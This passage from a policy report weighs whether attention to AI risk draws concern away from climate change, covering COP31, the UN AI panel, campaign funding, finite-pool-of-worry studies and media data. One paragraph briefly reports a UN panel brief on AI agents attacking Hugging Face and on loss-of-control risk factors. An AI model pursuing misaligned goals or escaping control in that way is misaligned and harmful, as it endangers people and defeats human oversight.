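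Observers disagree about who was to blame. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that blocked language on fossil fuels and a majority that refused a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, blames the EU. It relies partly on unnamed sources and reports that the EU threatened to walk out and claimed that 130 countries supported a "roadmap" away from fossil fuels, when more than 100 developing countries did not. Each source is close to one side of the dispute. Under the consensus rule, a majority would not have been enough for either side.

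The European Parliament's researchers also write that the parties left "empty-handed", which is too strong. The Turkish hosts counted 36 agreed agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. These included a new board for the Adaptation Fund and further work on indicators for measuring adaptation. According to Carbon Brief, the results on support for workers in declining industries and for countries hit by disasters were fairly limited or procedural. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035.

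Simon Stiell, who heads the convention's secretariat, expressed "deep disappointment" and spoke of reforming the process. Reform will take time, because decision-making was one of the items the parties could not agree on. That item, the programme on cutting emissions, and guidance for national plans now pass automatically to COP32, which Ethiopia will host in 2027.

The climate institutions have therefore been much better at regularly drawing attention to climate change than at producing new commitments. Climate change stayed on the agenda after the world's largest economy withdrew and after a summit's main text collapsed. But the consensus rule makes it hard to reach agreement on an item as well as to remove it, and groups of willing countries increasingly make their promises outside the formal talks.

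### Pandemics without the panic

Negotiations on a pandemic treaty continued even though the UN's respondents had come to see pandemics as much less important. WHO members decided to negotiate in December 2021, and their annual assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until the assembly adopts an annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications.

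The annex covers "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of germs that could cause a pandemic, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Developing countries remember sharing data during Covid-19 and then waiting for vaccines, so they want firm guarantees. Countries with large drug industries worry that strict terms would slow research.

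Negotiators missed their first deadline, May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. In September they were still discussing how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases would take part, and to whom an advisory group would report. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

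The talks have continued despite the loss of interest because specialised officials have a mandate, a schedule and a draft to work on. They have also continued since the United States left the WHO in January 2026. But low alarm may make deadlines easier to miss. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports a calm atmosphere in September and a shared view that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. In *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026), one of the pandemic agreement's architects warned that same month about the effects of delay.

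Greater alarm might not have helped. Negotiations on the main text began while Covid-19 was still killing thousands of people a day, and they took more than three years. Fear in 2021 got the process started, but the disputes over money and medicines were just as hard to settle then.

### The AI summits

AI has regular high-level meetings too, but no treaty requires them. Each summit took place because a government offered to host it, and each host chose the title and emphasis.

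| Date and place | Title | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU; plan for an international scientific report |
| May 2024, Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | Safety promises from 16 companies; plan to link national AI safety institutes |
| February 2025, Paris | AI Action Summit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign |
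| February 2026, New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | Declaration focused on access to AI and its use in development |

The AI summits dropped the word "safety" from their title after the first one. Some national institutes also changed their names. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A broader agenda gave more governments a reason to attend the summits, especially those that worry more about being left without AI than about losing control of it. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series held in a developing country. The broader agenda also left less time for the catastrophic risks that had prompted the first summit.

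Under the climate convention, unfinished agenda items carry over to the next conference even if its host dislikes them. The AI summits have no such rule and no permanent secretariat, so a subject can drop out because the next host has other interests. Their most durable product is the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Participants at the Bletchley summit asked for the report, and it has continued under hosts with quite different priorities. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

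### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

The UN's own arrangements began with a temporary body, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened in 2023. It finished its work in 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Governments accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and spent almost a year negotiating the details. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the two bodies by consensus in its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

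The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They produce a report every year and shorter briefs when needed. The resolution requires their work to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not recommend a law. It also limits them to non-military AI. Guterres seemed to overlook this limit in February 2026, when a journalist asked him about AI in war and he said he hoped the panel would clarify how armed forces were using the technology (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

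More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, it has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, with no more than two from any country. Their term runs until February 2029. The members chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

The consensus of 2025 had broken by February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and the United States' European and Asian allies voted in favour. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The panel's main opponent is therefore the country where most of the leading AI companies are based,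 although two Americans sit on the panel.

Money is the panel's other weakness. The resolution provided no new budget and told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources". It also invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which have to be public. When a reporter pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money by July, Guterres replied that there would be many possibilities of finding funds. The members are unpaid, as AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* notes, but meetings, travel and research support still cost money. In June Bengio told the General Assembly that an April retreat in Madrid had been vital and asked governments to keep funding such meetings, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

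By December 2026 the panel had produced a preliminary report and one brief. The report came out on 1 July, less than five months after the members were appointed, and covered seven areas, from the economy to child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the report's central message as a dilemma. Governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Ressa told the General Assembly that members from very different countries had agreed on most issues, but that seeking consensus had made the text more moderate. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The first full annual report is due in 2027.

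On 21 September the panel published a brief assessing the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the finding that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. It also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as company management.

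The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). It cannot make rules. Its co-chairs write a summary that governments do not negotiate, which, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out, reduces the summary's political weight. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the meeting ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance, aims that few governments would object to.

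In the statements that governments submitted, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules based on human rights law, while the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! found very little in the statements about where governments might deal with AI as a danger to peace or security. Access to the technology came up most consistently, and the three EJIL: Talk! contributors consider it the most likely source of real commitments. If they are right, the Dialogue could keep AI on the UN's agenda for years without doing much about the risks that put it there.

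The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, matters more because its co-chairs have to consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities. These would be the Dialogue's first negotiated text. The General Assembly can also reconsider the terms of both bodies at its review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the session that begins in September 2027.

### How the AI panel differs from the IPCC

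The UN's AI panel has the same basic job as the IPCC but a different relationship with governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* sets out many of the differences. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

| | IPCC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1988 | 2025 |
| Members | Governments, which nominate experts as authors | 40 experts, serving as individuals |
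| Work | Assesses existing research | Assesses existing research |
| Pace | Six or seven years per cycle | Annual report, with briefs in between |
| Government control | Governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve summaries | Governments appoint the members but do not review or approve the findings |
| Rules of procedure | Governments decide them together | The founding resolution set out no process for deciding them |
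| Related talks | Climate convention, whose members can negotiate treaties | Global Dialogue, a forum for discussion |
| Funding | Mostly voluntary payments by governments | Existing UN resources and voluntary payments |
| Duration | No fixed end | Open to review from 2027 |

The AI panel's clearest advantage over the IPCC is speed. It published its brief about two months after the Hugging Face attack, whereas a finding that misses the deadline for one IPCC report may wait years for the next. The panel would struggle to publish this quickly if it used several rounds of outside review, as the IPCC does. Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports.

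The panel's independence from governments was deliberate but contested. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. In the IPCC, by contrast, member governments argue over every line of the summaries. They have also repeatedly failed to agree on a timetable for the seventh round of reports, partly because some want the reports finished before the next review under the Paris Agreement in 2028.

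A government that has approved a summary line by line finds it awkward to dispute the science at the next conference. No government has accepted the AI panel's findings in this way, so any of them can ignore an unwelcome brief. Line-by-line approval offers only limited protection, though, since the United States left even after its officials had approved IPCC summaries for three decades.

The AI panel also faces a conflict of interest that climate scientists mostly avoid, because the companies it assesses employ many of the leading experts and pay for much of the research. Four of its 40 members had primary jobs at large American technology companies when Oweke wrote in June. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to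 guess which way any bias would run. Jaan Tallinn, for instance, was an early investor in Anthropic and is a leading funder of research on AI's dangers, so he has reasons to want both a successful AI company and strong warnings. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests, but the conflicts remain after they do.

### Who pays for campaigns

Official bodies can keep a subject on the calendar, but they rarely demand much of the governments that created them. Pressure on governments usually comes from campaigns, which need money and staff to keep going when public interest fades.

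A campaign's source of funding affects how long it survives. Greenpeace refuses donations from governments and companies and depends on about three million individual supporters, who rarely all leave at once. A foundation can withdraw after a single board meeting, as the MacArthur Foundation did from nuclear arms control. Groups that depend mainly on volunteers are also fragile. Just Stop Oil, a British group whose supporters blocked roads and risked prison, announced in March 2025 that it would end its three-year protest campaign. Professional organisations also struggle when interest falls. 350.org suspended its work in the United States and several other countries late in 2025 after its income dropped by about a quarter.

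Campaigns about AI risk have fewer members than climate campaigns and depend on fewer donors. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute got most of its wealth from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021, then worth about $665 million, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Stephen McAleese, a researcher who tracks the field, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. That is enough to maintain expertise through a quiet period, but many of them could lose their jobs if one or two donors changed their minds. Local groups fighting data centres might give the cause a broader base if their members come to care about AI risk as well as electricity bills and water.

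Climate philanthropy is far larger than philanthropy for AI safety. The ClimateWorks Foundation, an American organisation that tracks climate giving, estimated that foundations and individuals gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion to limit climate change in 2023. The range is wide because many individual gifts are private. Estimates of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024 are around $100 million, roughly 1% of the climate figure. This comparison is incomplete because it leaves out other funders. Governments and AI companies also pay for safety research, and governments spend vastly more than charities on clean energy.

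The gap has probably narrowed since. In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people, although much of the money is for education, work, democracy and the arts rather than catastrophic risk. That month the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, promised $25 billion to cure diseases and protect against AI's dangers. It did not set a date for spending the money or say how much would go to each.

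Two members of Humanity AI, the MacArthur and Packard foundations, have also been important funders of climate work. Their membership does not show that they cut climate funding, since a foundation's total budget can grow. Bill Gates is the best-known donor to have pulled back from part of his climate work. His organisation Breakthrough Energy dismissed its policy staff in March 2025, months before his memo on climate priorities. But the memo argued for more spending on health and farming in poor countries, not on AI safety.

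The overall figures do not suggest a large transfer either. Climate giving rose by about 20% in 2023, the year AI risk became an international issue. Even if all AI safety funding in 2024 had come out of climate budgets, it would have reduced them by only about 1%. A transfer of that size could still hurt particular climate groups, and the loss could be greater if climate funders pay the larger sums promised for AI safety since 2025.

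## Whether attention to one risk reduces concern about another

Even if AI safety takes little money from climate work, it could still take some of the time and worry the public gives to climate change. Psychologists have proposed two ways in which one danger might reduce concern about another. Most tests of them use Covid-19, which came to dominate the news within weeks and gave researchers clear periods before and after to compare.

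### Two hypotheses

In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have a limited capacity for absorbing bad events, which recovers over time. The psychologist Elke Weber later used the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. It became the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, which holds that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others.

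The weaker *finite pool of attention* hypothesis holds only that paying more attention to one threat means paying less to others. During a war, someone could stop reading about climate change and still think it just as serious as before.

| If alarm about AI rises | Finite pool of worry | Finite pool of attention alone |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change's share of news and posts | Probably falls | Falls |
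| How often people think or talk about the climate | Probably falls | Falls |
| How worried the same people say they are about it | Falls | Stays the same |
| Support for climate policy | Probably falls | Stays the same, at least at first |

A drop in tweets about the climate could mean that people are less worried about it or only that they are paying it less attention, although some researchers have counted it as evidence of less worry. Rankings like AXA's can't settle the question either, because a risk can fall in rank without people worrying less about it. The best test is to ask the same people to rate their worry about each risk separately, before and after a new danger appears. Comparing different people at a single moment is less reliable, since some people are anxious about most things.

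### Covid-19 and the climate

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, treated the start of the pandemic as a natural experiment in the United States, Italy and China. Weber co-wrote the paper, so this was not a test by opponents of the worry hypothesis. An early presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), lists about 15,000 survey responses from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative American survey in April 2020, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

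The supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* gives the detailed results. For the survey columns below, the researchers compared people's answers with that day's number of Covid-19 cases. For the other two columns, they compared each topic's weekly coverage with coverage of Covid-19.

| Topic | Worry | How much people thought about it | Social media | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
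| Climate change | Rose slightly | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Terrorism | No clear change | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| The economy | Rose | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Unemployment | Rose | Rose | Rose | Rose |

The pandemic reduced attention to climate change and terrorism but increased attention to the economy and jobs, which Covid-19 was visibly damaging. Worry about the climate did not fall as cases rose. Sisco and colleagues conclude that attention may be finite but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

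A result in the supplement weakens this conclusion. The statistical model separates the effect of case numbers from a steady trend over time, and on that trend climate worry fell by roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points between December and August. The slight rise linked to Covid-19 cases is what remained after the model removed this decline. Because cases were also growing for much of the period, the model may have attributed some of the pandemic's effect to the time trend.

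The American survey has a different weakness, as it links worry about Covid-19 to worry about climate change without establishing that one caused the other. Among its 5,059 respondents, each extra point of worry about Covid-19 went with about half a point more worry about climate change, even after adjustment for party, ideology, age and income. The link with worry about the economy was much weaker (0.17), and the link with worry about illegal immigration was close to zero (0.01). General anxiety alone would not explain this pattern, because it should also have linked worry about Covid-19 to worry about illegal immigration. But trust in scientists could explain it, because scientists were warning about both the virus and the climate.

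Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) came closer to the ideal test in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*. They questioned the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. Respondents also became slightly more likely to agree that climate change was real and that people were causing it.

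When respondents were asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19. For the future of the United Kingdom, 42% chose climate change and 43% chose Covid-19.

Attention to climate change did fall. Evensen and colleagues searched about 124 million tweets sent from Britain and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Over the same months, the British public's concern about climate change barely changed.

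A third of the original respondents did not return for the second survey. The questions were also more about beliefs than feelings, and someone can judge a danger to be serious without worrying much about it. Climate strikes and the Australian wildfires took place between the two surveys and may have hidden an effect of the pandemic. However, respondents who had heard of these events changed their views no more than the others did.

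The best evidence for a finite pool of worry comes from the content of climate tweets rather than their number. As Covid-19 cases and deaths rose between 2019 and 2021, tweets about climate change became less negative and expressed less fear and anger. But the same change would have occurred if the most frightened people had switched to tweeting about the virus, leaving calmer people to discuss the climate.

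### Recessions, disasters and wars

Research on other crises gives the worry hypothesis more support. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews much of it. Concern about climate change seems to have fallen in Britain and the United States after the 2008 financial crisis. Argentine farmers who became more concerned about the climate became less concerned about politics. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, greater concern about some dangers went with less concern about others. During the pandemic, researchers found a small decline in climate concern in Norway but an increase in several other European countries. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, also describes the evidence as mixed.

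Evensen and colleagues suggest that time may explain the difference between 2008 and 2020. In 2008 many people had only recently begun to think about climate change, so a recession could displace their concern. By 2020 climate change may have become a "permanent member" of their pool of worry. Whitmarsh, a co-author, had reported the effect of the 2008 recession herself, so she had no obvious reason to play it down. If this explanation is right, AI today may be more like climate change in 2008, and a recession or a war could reduce concern about AI more easily than AI could reduce concern about the climate.

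A recession also differs from most new dangers because it makes people poorer. They may oppose climate policy because they feel unable to afford it, and then persuade themselves that the problem is less serious. Concern about climate change would then fall even if there were no limit on how much people can worry. Warnings about AI would not have the same effect unless they came with job losses.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in the autumn of 2023, more than a year and a half into the full-scale Russian invasion. About 52% said the war had changed their lives completely, and 49% were rather or very worried about personally facing extreme weather linked to climate change within three years. Living through a war had clearly not stopped people from worrying about other risks, but without a survey from before the invasion, we can't tell how many would have been worried about extreme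 weather in peacetime.

An experiment by Genschel and colleagues, which Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe, comes closer to showing cause and effect. Europeans who read messages mentioning Covid-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read messages about the climate alone. The climate-only messages argued for climate action, so mentioning a second crisis may have weakened the argument without reducing anyone's underlying concern. In Germany, Rinscheid and Koos found no decline in people's willingness to support climate action in the face of the war in Ukraine.

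### A new war on Bluesky

In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) followed the same users of the social network Bluesky for a year to find out whether individual people switch from one subject to another or different people start posting. Counts of posts cannot distinguish between the two. The new crisis they studied was the war between Iran, the United States and Israel that began on 28 February 2026. The data covered 645.5 million reposts, in which a user passes someone else's post on to their own followers. A language model sorted the posts into five categories, with an estimated accuracy of 97%.

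The table shows how the average user's reposts shifted between categories, in percentage points, among the 849,032 people who were active throughout.

| Category | When the war began | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, US and Israel | +2.18 | −1.73 |
| Israel and Palestine | +0.30 | −0.17 |
| Russia and Ukraine | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Other politics | −3.90 | −0.51 |
| Not political | +1.50 | +2.43 |

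Interest in the closely related conflict between Israel and Palestine rose slightly, much as interest in the economy had risen alongside Covid-19. Interest in other politics fell the most, but it fell considerably more than interest in the war rose, and it did not recover when interest in the war declined. The fall must therefore have had another cause, perhaps a general weariness with politics.

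Shares of attention have to add up to 100%, so a new subject always reduces the share of at least one other. Kalashi and colleagues therefore also counted reposts. People who reposted more about the war generally reposted more about other subjects too, because they were spending more time on the site or using it more actively. Total attention can apparently grow for a while in an emergency.

The averages hide a large difference between users. When the new war began, 86% of people who already followed the war in Ukraine changed their habits more than they had in the previous three months, compared with 43% of all users. Nearly half of those who had focused mainly on Ukraine switched to focusing mainly on Iran, although many later switched back. If this also applies to AI, a new danger would mainly divert the attention of people who already follow world problems, the people climate campaigns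 rely on.

This is a guess, because the study had no category for AI or climate change. Posts about climate policy would have counted as "other politics", along with posts about elections and taxes. Reposts also don't measure worry. Research on Covid-19 and the climate suggests that losses of attention can be temporary. Kalashi and colleagues cite Repke and colleagues' analysis of 13.5 million tweets, in which attention to the climate fell at the start of the pandemic and then recovered towards its earlier level.

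### Warnings about AI and worries about AI

The most closely related experiments on AI examine whether its existential risks draw attention away from its immediate harms, rather than from climate change. Critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

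Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One of these groups read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group, the control, read nothing. Participants then rated various outcomes on several measures, including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were and how great their impact would be.

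The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms:

| Rating of present harms after extinction headlines | First result | Result in the third and largest study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, uncertain |
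| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the only sign of distraction. It was not quite statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not reappear in the third study, which was meant partly to check such results. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

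*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this that people should generally assume claims of distraction to be false. That goes too far, because participants saw five headlines once and answered immediately, while critics are worried about years of coverage. The questionnaire also reminded participants of each harm by naming it, so the experiments could not have detected a reader who still thought biased algorithms were a serious problem but had stopped thinking about them.

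The result is even harder to extend to climate change. Extinction and bias are both dangers of AI, so a headline about one can make the other seem more plausible. The Covid-19 and Bluesky studies both suggest that related subjects gain attention together while unrelated ones lose it. Present AI harms were therefore among the subjects that extinction warnings were least likely to displace. The more general finding, that a frightening new idea need not reduce an existing worry, does still apply.

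Hoes and Gilardi may already have more direct evidence. One of their 19 outcomes is the importance of "other societal issues", but they report no result for it in the main text of their article. Their data are public, so other researchers could check whether those issues included climate change and, if so, whether the extinction headlines affected how important participants considered it.

Evidence from events in 2023 is similar to the laboratory results and has similar limits. If extinction warnings had crowded out concern about present harms, laws and funding should have shifted away from those harms too. But President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference. The Bletchley summit was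 a partial exception, since three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

Funding for groups that work on present harms also continued. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. However, foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so this one may have been under discussion before the statement appeared.

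Google searches for AI ethics organisations and their leading figures mostly stayed as common during and after the warnings of spring 2023 as they had been before. After controlling for general interest in AI, searches about existential risk had no clear relationship with searches on most other subjects, though they were associated with slightly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly fewer about AI and copyright.

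ChatGPT drew a huge new audience to AI in those months. That audience could have raised interest in every AI subject at once, even if extinction warnings were drawing attention away from some of them. Climate change had no similar boost, so the 2023 record provides little evidence about whether AI as a whole was taking attention from other causes.

Some members of the public see AI risk as competing with other priorities. In earlier polling by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59% of people agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons for disagreement. The most common, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often. If the two samples are comparable, about 9% of the public disagree for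 this reason. Those who cited climate change put it ahead of AI, so they are hardly an example of attention to AI reducing concern about the climate.

### AI and climate change in the news

News coverage allows a direct comparison of AI and climate change, but the usual measure, each subject's share of all stories, can mislead. Suppose a news site publishes 10,000 stories in one year, and consider two possible versions of the next year:

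| | First year | Next year, site grows | Next year, site shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stories | 10,000 | 14,000 | 8,000 |
| AI stories | 200 (2%) | 1,400 (10%) | 800 (10%) |
| Climate stories | 300 | 350 | 260 |
| Climate share | 3% | 2.5% | 3.25% |

Climate change's share of stories falls if the site grows, even though it publishes 50 more stories about the subject, and rises if the site shrinks, even though it publishes 40 fewer. AI's share increases fivefold in both cases, so it does not determine whether climate coverage grows or shrinks. A story can also count towards both subjects, such as one about a data centre's emissions.

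Newspaper coverage of climate change has fallen since 2021. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO), an academic project that counts stories in newspapers around the world, found 14% fewer climate stories in 2025 than in 2024 and 38% fewer than in 2021, the record year. *Media shied away from climate coverage in 2025 despite increased reader interest* (2026) reports these figures. According to its title, reader interest rose as coverage fell, which is one reason to doubt that editors were just following their audience. In the first half of 2026 the count was almost 32% lower than in the first half of 2025, according to MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026).

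The share of news stories that mention climate change has also fallen in the United States. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) cites a count by the media watchdog FAIR, which searched 248 online outlets for the phrase "climate change". The phrase appeared in 2.4% of stories in 2021, 1.3% in 2025 and 1.1% in the first three months of 2026.

AI now gets far more media coverage than climate change. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) compared mentions of the two subjects in more than 1,600 English-language outlets. Mentions of AI surged in 2025 while climate change "barely broke through", and AI's share of coverage stayed at around 10% through June 2026.

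This is a real reversal in attention, but the timing makes it doubtful that AI caused it. Climate coverage peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, and its later changes do not match those in AI coverage very well either. By June 2026, climate coverage had risen for two months in a row and was only 13% below its level the previous June, although Simon's figures show no drop in AI coverage that could explain the rise.

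The Iran war did not start the decline in climate coverage, though it may have made it somewhat worse. In February 2026, which included only one day of the war, coverage was already down 31% from a year before, according to MeCCO's *Media and Climate Change Observatory Monthly Summary* (2026). In March, the first full month of fighting, it was down 38%, as MeCCO's *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026) reports. The March figure alone would therefore overstate how much the war displaced climate coverage.

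Most AI coverage is also not about dangers that could rival climate change in scale. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed the risks that news media in 27 countries associated with AI. Economic, political and other social risks dominated, while existential risk received little attention and environmental damage almost none. If AI news does displace climate stories, reports about companies, products and jobs probably account for most of the effect, and warnings of extinction for only a little.

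### Speeches and company earnings calls

Governments' speeches have changed less than news coverage. UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023) describes a computer analysis of world leaders' speeches at that year's General Assembly. The subjects that concerned every region were climate, development and peace. The leaders spoke in September 2023, four months after the extinction statement and two months after the Security Council's first meeting on AI, so climate change remained a top concern despite that year's excitement about AI.

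Later sessions need a similar count. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* (2025) analyses the 2025 speeches, but it focuses on what governments said about AI and digital technology, so it is a poor basis for comparing AI with other subjects. The UN publishes its members' speeches every year, so counting mentions of AI and climate change in every speech since 2015 would be fairly easy. This would show whether the countries that began talking about AI also began saying less about the climate.

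Companies have changed more. Managers of large American companies discuss their results with investors in quarterly earnings calls. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"*, found the term "AI" in 337 of 498 calls (68%) for the first quarter of 2026, the highest number in ten years and about twice the five-year average.

By contrast, companies talked less about the environment. S&P Global, a financial data company, counted more than 1,100 mentions of climate-related terms by 400 companies in the second quarter of 2021, and 272 mentions by 133 companies in the last quarter of 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Talk on S&P 500 Earnings Calls Drops by Three-Quarters* (2025) reports a similar fall, of 76% in three years.

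S&P Global (2025) also tracked several subjects in the same calls during the six months after Donald Trump's election in November 2024. Mentions of sustainability fell in all eight sectors of the economy, while mentions of AI rose in only one. Growing talk about AI therefore cannot have displaced sustainability in the other seven, even though the figures above, taken together, look like substitution. Tariffs are a better candidate, since mentions of them rose in all eight sectors. Political hostility to climate policy is another, because a company can avoid criticism by keeping quiet about its targets.

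Covid-19 had a much faster effect. Fortune (2020) reported a Bloomberg analysis of calls for the first quarter of that year, in which mentions of climate change fell in a single quarter by 58% at energy companies, 53% at technology companies and 69% at financial companies. Mentions later recovered and peaked in 2021 and 2022. The current decline has been slower and has lasted longer. According to S&P Global, most companies and investors were still keeping their climate targets, so attention again fell further than stated priority.

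### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment has randomly assigned people to see news about AI risk and then measured their concern about climate change. Researchers could do this with a few changes to Hoes and Gilardi's method.

Researchers might send participants a short news digest every day for a month, identical for everyone except for two stories. Those stories would be about extinction from AI for the first group, ordinary AI business news for the second, another frightening danger, such as antibiotic resistance, for the third, and sport for the fourth. If the first group became less concerned about climate change and the third did not, the cause would be something specific to AI risk. If both groups became less concerned, the cause would be a finite pool of worry. If concern fell equally in the first two groups, the cause would be AI as a subject, whether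 or not the news was alarming.

At the end, and again some weeks later, the researchers would measure three outcomes:

- *Climate concern*, on a scale that does not require participants to rank it against anything else.
- *Support for climate policy*, including policies that would cost participants money.
- *Donations*. Each participant would receive $10 to keep or give to a climate charity. Half would also have the option of giving to a charity that works on AI risk, to see whether the two compete directly for the same money.

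They should also measure attention before mentioning the climate, for instance by asking participants to name the world's most important problems or by recording which headlines they open.

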